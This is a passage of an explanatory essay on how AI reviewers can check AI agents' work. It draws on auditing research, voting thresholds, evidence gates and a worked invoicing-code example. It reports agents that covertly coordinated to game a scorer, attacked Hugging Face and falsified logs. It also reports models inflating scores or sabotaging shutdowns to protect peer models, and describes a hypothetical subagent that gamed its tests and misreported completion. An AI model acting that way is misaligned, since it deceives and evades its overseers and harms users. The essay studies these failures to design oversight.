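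Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms. But some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39 percent of particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks.

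The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved them for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The estimated reduction depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

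#### How much did the repeat checks contribute?

The experiment can't show how much of these gains came from the repeat checks, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. There is weaker evidence from the second year, when accuracy pay began and auditors' reported pollution at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. The pay depended on the repeat checks, so this suggests that checks are more effective when money depends on the result. But the timing wasn't randomised, and the estimate relies on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have changed.

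The other evidence comes from the plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect repeat checks until the researchers ran some near the end of the study. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at one of these plants reported more accurately at plants in this group. Duflo and colleagues call this tentative evidence that the risk of a check had an effect of its own.

They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat checks alone would do little while plants could still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors would keep winning business. Without the checks, a plant could undo the effect of higher pay by paying the auditor on the side. So the experiment supports repeat checks as part of a system in which the delegate does not choose or pay its reviewer.

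Checking one reading in five can still be a serious threat to a reviewer who cheats often. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20 percent chance of a repeat check, the chance that at least one is checked is 89 percent. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical alternative: the principal secretly changes something and sees whether the reviewer reports it. In software, the principal could plant a known bug.

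### AI agents that coordinate

Unlike a legislature, a principal with AI reviewers can keep each reviewer from learning that the others exist. A reviewer that believes it is alone knows of nobody to leave the work to or collude with. However, the reviewers may eventually learn about each other.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in complete isolation from one another. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and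 datasets, apparently to learn more about how the scorer worked.

METR examined 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 percent joined in. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

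Some agents even risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. This is the opposite of the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone wants somebody else to make the sacrifice. It suggests that a principal who relies on many AI agents may need to worry more about collusion than about shirking, although METR did not compare the two. Collusion also needed less support than it does in committees, because the agents had a common goal and did not need years of exchanged favours.

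The agents also tampered with the evidence a reviewer would use. METR found falsified entries, all apparently small, in about 7 percent of the activity records it examined. Even an honest reviewer could be misled if they judged an agent only by such a record.

The investigation had only three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI models that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. More importantly, the agents were taking a test, not reviewing anyone's work, so the incident shows that AI agents can overcome an intended separation and cooperate on a large scale, but not how often AI reviewers would do so.

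*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) comes closer to the case of a reviewer that shields a delegate. It reports that models sometimes act to protect another model without being given that goal. All the models tested did this, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In some cases they deliberately put errors in their answers or interfered with a shutdown. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes inflating scores as one way models protect others from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. A reviewer that did this would give the principal a false report in the delegate's favour.

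This differs from the leniency that Cuadron and Gupta found when models reviewed their own code. Those reviewers did not know who had written the code, and may simply have misread the request in the same way as the code's writer. Here, the model knows that its answer will affect another model.

The causes are unclear. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that models may be imitating human behaviour in their training data, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. Every model showed the behaviour, but this doesn't show how common it would be in routine code review, where a bad verdict usually leads to a correction rather than a shutdown.

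If the reviewer shields other models because it knows the consequences, a principal could reduce the shielding by not telling it whose work it is judging or what follows a bad verdict. To check whether shielding still occurs, she could have a person repeat a random sample of the reviews, as in the Gujarat design. She could also give the reviewer the same faulty work twice, once with a warning that a bad score will shut down the model that wrote it and once without, and compare the scores.

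## What a reviewer may do with its finding: advise, block or replace

A principal has to decide what a reviewer may do with its finding. If the reviewer may only *advise*, the principal reads the finding and decides for herself. If the reviewer may *block*, the work stops until the delegate changes it or the principal overrules the objection. If the reviewer may *replace*, its version takes effect instead of the delegate's.

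AI systems already differ in how much power they give a reviewer. The tool described in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* comments on proposed code changes but leaves approval to a human. In Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' system for financial analysis, a critic can reject work, which sends it back to the agents that produced it.

If the delegate is biased, the reviewer's own bias matters more as its power grows. Suppose that the status quo is at 80, that everyone knows the facts, and that a delegate at 20 makes the proposal. The principal at 50 adds a reviewer at 75:

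| What the reviewer may do | Outcome | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 20 | 900 |
| Block | 70 | 400 |
| Replace | 75 | 625 |
| Offer its own version, with the choice left to the principal | 50 | 0 |

A reviewer that can block will accept only outcomes at least as close to 75 as the status quo is, and of these the delegate likes 70 best. A reviewer that can replace chooses 75 itself, which makes it a second delegate that nobody checks. With the status quo at 60, the power to replace leaves the principal worse off than having no reviewer (a loss of 625 instead of 100).

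If the problem is mistakes rather than bias, the best rule depends on how often reviewers miss faults and how often they raise false alarms.

### Three reviewers and three ways to count their flags

Suppose three reviewers each flag 80 percent of faulty changes and 10 percent of sound ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Faulty changes blocked | Sound changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 80% | 10% |
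| Any flag blocks | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Two flags block | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| Only three flags block | 51.2% | 0.1% |

If any one reviewer's flag can block a change, only the 0.8 percent of faulty changes that all three reviewers miss get through. But a sound change then needs all three approvals, which it gets only 0.9³ = 72.9 percent of the time. Of the three rules, only majority rule is better than a single reviewer at both blocking faulty changes and approving sound ones.

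That doesn't make it the best rule everywhere. The next table counts the mistakes of both kinds in 1,000 changes:

| Share of changes that are faulty | Any flag blocks | Two flags block | Only three flags block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 258 | 32 | 25 |
| 20% | 218 | 43 | 98 |
| 80% | 61 | 89 | 391 |

The rules differ only in how they treat split votes. Two approvals and one flag occur for 24.3 percent of sound changes and 9.6 percent of faulty ones, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. The principal should therefore accept such a change unless faulty changes outnumber sound ones by more than that ratio, which happens when more than about 72 percent of all changes are faulty. One approval and two flags are about 14 times as likely when the change is faulty, so she should block it unless fewer than about 7 percent of all changes are faulty.

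These limits apply when both mistakes are equally harmful. If letting a fault through is ten times as harmful as blocking a sound change, blocking on any flag becomes the best rule once about 20 percent of the work is faulty.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this trade-off in organisations by comparing two ways of combining fallible judgements about whether to accept a project. In a *hierarchy*, a project needs approval at every level, so one rejection blocks it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough. A hierarchy resembles a rule that two committees must both clear a bill, and a polyarchy resembles a rule that either may release it. However, Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone wants the same result and differs only in judgement.

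Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, which can require any number of approvals in between. If each of n members approves a project with probability p, the chance of at least k approvals is

h = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members from n. For the three reviewers, p is 0.9 for sound work and 0.2 for faulty work. With k = 2, sound work passes 97.2 percent of the time and faulty work 10.4 percent.

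They prove that the best k rises as the projects get worse, either because more of them are bad or because a bad one does more damage. The best k also rises with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of members added. A principal who keeps adding reviewers and still lets any single flag block a change therefore makes her rule too strict. With ten reviewers like these, 65 percent of sound changes would get at least one flag.

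Hierarchies and polyarchies can save effort because they work in sequence and stop early. If 20 percent of changes are faulty, a hierarchy of three reviewers needs about 2.4 reviews per change and a polyarchy about 1.4, while a committee always needs three. But reviewing in sequence causes delay, which is longest for work that a hierarchy accepts. The top level of a hierarchy also doesn't see what a lower level rejected.

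All these figures assume that reviewers judge the same way under every rule, but a reviewer with a veto has a reason to use it sparingly. Suppose that any flag blocks a change, that 20 percent of changes are faulty, and that one of three reviewers sees a problem. Its verdict matters only if the other two approve, and then the change is still sound about 91 percent of the time. A reviewer that wanted as few mistakes as possible would therefore approve the change. Sah and Stiglitz give conditions under which such strategic thinking changes nothing, but they compare only following the evidence with doing the opposite, and leave out the option of approving regardless of the evidence.

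### When reviewers miss most faults

The assumed catch rate of 80 percent is high for AI reviewers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. The models typically recognised more than 96 percent of the valid feedback as valid, but less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback as invalid. These models are older, but most reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's tests of current models also accepted more than three quarters of the wrong changes.

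A majority vote makes this weakness worse. If three independent reviewers each catch 25 percent of faults, a majority of them will catch only about 16 percent. Similarly, a majority vote of the 14 models caught only 19 percent of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues did better with a *minority veto*, which required only four flags out of 14. It caught 31 percent of the invalid feedback and still passed 95.5 percent of the valid feedback.

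The veto suits its original purpose, which was to estimate how often each model's feedback was valid. It would be less attractive as a gate. About 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so out of 1,000 items the veto would block about 23 invalid ones and 42 valid ones. The choice of four was also based on human labels for the same kind of data, so another task might need a different number.

A principal can instead set a limit on how much sound work she is willing to lose and look for the rule that catches the most faults within it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) applied this test to rules for combining 16 sampled judgements of each solution. In one set of comparisons, rejecting a solution if any judgement was negative nearly always exceeded the limit. Rejecting only when all 16 were negative usually stayed within it, but caught at most a third of the bad solutions.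 In another set, rejecting on any negative judgement caught 83 percent of the bad solutions whenever it stayed within the limit.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) provides the evidence that a principal gains by choosing the threshold deliberately. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the items, used those rates to choose how many approvals to require, and measured the results on the other half. The share of bad items varied between comparisons, as did the harm assigned to approving a bad item and to rejecting a good one.

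On their scale, the average loss was 60.3 under majority voting and 52.5 with thresholds chosen this way. Also allowing for correlated errors reduced it to 50.8. So more than four fifths of the gain came from matching the threshold to the costs and error rates, which needs only past cases with known answers. The test was narrow, since the models gave one-word verdicts without reasoning first and each faulty program contained one planted error.

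An even number of reviewers also needs a rule for ties. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four models judged conversations conducted by two AI agents and split two to two on 27 percent of them. On retail tasks, counting ties as acceptances exaggerated the difference between the agents by 8.3 percentage points, while counting them as rejections left an error of half a point.

### Replacement with and without evidence

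A reviewer that can replace work can do more damage than one that can only block it, because a mistaken objection then turns good work into bad work. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) measured how often this happens. A language model reviewed a proposal to choose one of seven options. The chosen option had to meet a protected requirement and, among the options that did, do best on a second goal.

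Ali then applied two rules to the same review. Under *broad override*, the reviewer's recommendation took effect if a program could read it. Under the *evidence gate*, it took effect only if the reviewer had correctly recorded figures showing that the proposal broke the requirement and that the replacement met it. An ordinary program checked these figures against the task data.

There were two sets of 96 tasks. In the spatial tasks, seven parties each had an ideal point, and a policy was permitted only if it was within a set distance of one protected party's ideal point. The best policy was the permitted one with the smallest total distance from all seven points. In the portfolio tasks, the reviewer compared packages of public projects, which had to stay within a budget and reach enough of a protected group. The best package was the permitted one with the largest total benefit. Each task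 ran three times, with a different proposal each time: the best option, one that broke a requirement, and one that was permitted but not the best.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled by broad override | Improvements that the evidence gate gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen3-8B | 85 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| Spatial | Mistral-Small-24B | 85 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
| Portfolio | Qwen3-8B | 57 of 96 | 49 of 96 |
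| Portfolio | Mistral-Small-24B | 39 of 96 | 84 of 96 |

The gate could not spoil a correct proposal or improve a permitted one, because nobody can produce accurate figures showing that a permitted option breaks the requirement. The experiment's contribution is to measure the size of these effects. The gate kept nearly all the useful repairs of proposals that broke a requirement, but on the portfolio tasks it discarded a great many improvements that the reviewers were able to make.

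As with the voting rules, the better choice depends on the incoming proposals. Among proposals that break no requirement, the gate led to the best option more often than broad override when more than 2.3 percent (Qwen) or 6.6 percent (Mistral) of the spatial proposals were already correct. On the portfolio tasks, the thresholds were 46 percent (Qwen) and 68 percent (Mistral). When Qwen wrote its own proposals for the spatial tasks, only 8 of 96 were correct. Broad override made 7 of those 8 wrong and corrected 2 others.

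The original format always called for a recommendation, which might have made the reviewers more likely to change proposals. So Ali ran 48 of the spatial tasks again and let the reviewer retain the proposal, replace it or escalate the case. Qwen now retained all 48 correct proposals, but it also retained 19 of the 48 that broke the requirement and improved none of the merely permitted ones. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model escalated any cases, so a principal can't assume that a reviewer will ask for help when given the option.

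Both models are small by current standards, and Ali ran compressed versions on a single Apple computer. The models chose from tables of seven options with known right answers. One reviewer examined each proposal, and when the models wrote their own proposals, the same model wrote and reviewed each one. A stronger reviewer might spoil far fewer good proposals. The results show that broad override can be harmful, but the rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do with real code.

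The gate in these tasks is also somewhat artificial, because a program that can check the reviewer's figures against the data could have found the broken requirement without a reviewer. Evidence gates are more useful where a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm. Software has many such faults. A reviewer may need hours to find an input that makes a program fail, but anyone can then run the program on that input.

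The check itself can be wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs written by language models and found that most false rejections (88 to 96 percent for each model in the archived records) came from programs that rejected everything. A principal can easily catch this fault by running every new check on work she already knows is sound.

### One coding task from start to finish

Suppose a person asks a coding subagent to repair an invoicing program: "Customers billed on the 31st get the wrong date in shorter months. Bill them on the last day of the month, and don't change anyone else's dates." The program currently calculates one month after 31 January as 3 March. Two of its 40 tests fail. One checks for 28 February, and the other tries to open an invoice using an account that lacks permission.

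The subagent was rewarded in training for passing tests. It moves every billing date after the 28th to the 28th, and it removes the check that stops customers from opening each other's invoices. All 40 tests now pass, and it reports that the task is complete. Many people would accept that report. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

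Three reviewers receive the entire change. None of them sees the subagent's reasoning or another reviewer's findings before submitting its own.

| Reviewer | What it also sees | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The rest of the program, which it can run on any date | 31 March now leads to 28 April instead of 30 April |
| Security | The access rules and several test accounts | One customer can open another's invoice |
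| Fidelity to the request | The person's exact words, and the program's output before and after | 37 customers billed on the 29th or 30th have new dates, and nobody asked for a change to the access rules |

Their mandates overlap on purpose. The correctness and fidelity reviewers both cover the dates, and the security and fidelity reviewers both cover the missing permission check. If the security reviewer had overlooked the missing check, the fidelity reviewer could still have objected that it was unrelated to the request.

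Each reviewer reports directly to the person. A coordinating AI may merge duplicates and put the most serious findings first, but the person can open every original report, and the subagent can't edit any of them. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* describes a similar tool, in which several agents look for different classes of problem and a further step tests their findings against the code's behaviour before posting them as comments.

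#### Which findings block the change

Under an evidence gate, a finding blocks the change if it comes with a demonstration that a program can repeat. The security reviewer supplies a short script that logs in as one customer and opens another's invoice. The script fails on the old code and succeeds on the new code, so the change goes back to the subagent without taking the person's time. The other two reviewers can do the same with 31 March and with the list of 37 customers. A statement that the code "looks fragile", without a demonstration, would go to her as advice.

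The subagent might respond with a special rule for 31 March, since that would pass the demonstration. The correctness reviewer therefore explains the general fault, gives one example, and holds back other dates to test in the next round.

None of the reviewers may replace the code. If the correctness reviewer rewrote the date rule and its version took effect at once, nobody would have examined that version. The reviewer can still suggest a rewrite, which then has to pass the other two reviewers like any other change.

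#### What happens when the reviewers disagree

The subagent's next version restores the permission check and uses the last day of the month whenever the billing day doesn't exist. This solves the original problem, but it also changes the February invoice date for customers billed on the 30th from 2 March to 28 February. The correctness reviewer approves, because the old date came from the same fault. The fidelity reviewer objects, because the person said not to change anyone else's dates. The security reviewer finds nothing wrong.

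By majority vote the change would pass, two to one. But the security reviewer has no opinion about February, so its approval isn't evidence on the point in dispute. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes a similar failure among parties that share a decision model. A harmful edit passed because the two parties it didn't affect outvoted the one it did. When the rule was unanimity instead and some of the data were wrong, a mistaken party vetoed the correct fix in 32 of 200 simulated cases. The paper's remedy was to let a veto stand only if somebody measured the disputed cases again. The new measurement was always right in the simulation, so the remedy was bound to work there.

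A new measurement wouldn't help with the invoices, because both reviewers agree on what the program does. They disagree about what the person meant, which only she can settle. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues likewise send fundamental conflicts between critics to a human, along with work that critics keep rejecting. The coordinating AI should ask her about the disputed case in one sentence: "Should customers billed on the 30th also move to 28 February?" That is easier to answer than two opposing verdicts on the whole change, which a principal may be tempted to ignore.

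#### How much the person can examine

Reviewers create work for the person as well as saving it. Anthropic reports that code output per engineer tripled in a year, and that many changes got only a skim. After it introduced its AI reviewer, the share of changes with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, and someone has to read those comments. The company is describing its own product, and the increase doesn't show how many faults anyone fixed.

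Suppose that subagents return 60 changes a day, that 20 percent are faulty, and that the person has two hours for review. At twenty minutes each, she can examine six. If three interchangeable reviewers have the error rates from the earlier calculation, a typical day looks like this:

| Flags | Changes | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13 | 9% |
| 2 | 6 | 78% |
| 3 | 6 | 99% |

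A majority vote alone makes about 2.6 mistakes a day. If she examines the six changes with two flags and always judges them correctly, she saves about 1.3 sound changes that the vote would have blocked. Examining six changes picked at random would correct only about 0.3 mistakes. Examining every split vote would take her more than six hours.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) derives a similar result for reviewers that make both kinds of mistake equally often. For them, a further check helps most when the vote is nearly tied. But if missing a fault does more than about two and a half times as much harm as blocking a sound change, she should spend her time on the changes with one flag instead.

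She should still look at an unflagged change now and then. The 0.3 percent figure holds only if the reviewers' errors are independent. If they all miss the same kind of fault, those faults will be among the 35 changes that nobody flagged.

The person's own attention is also limited. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention. They also cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. For the few changes she examines closely, she would do better to read the request and the code and reach her own verdict before opening the reviewers' verdicts.
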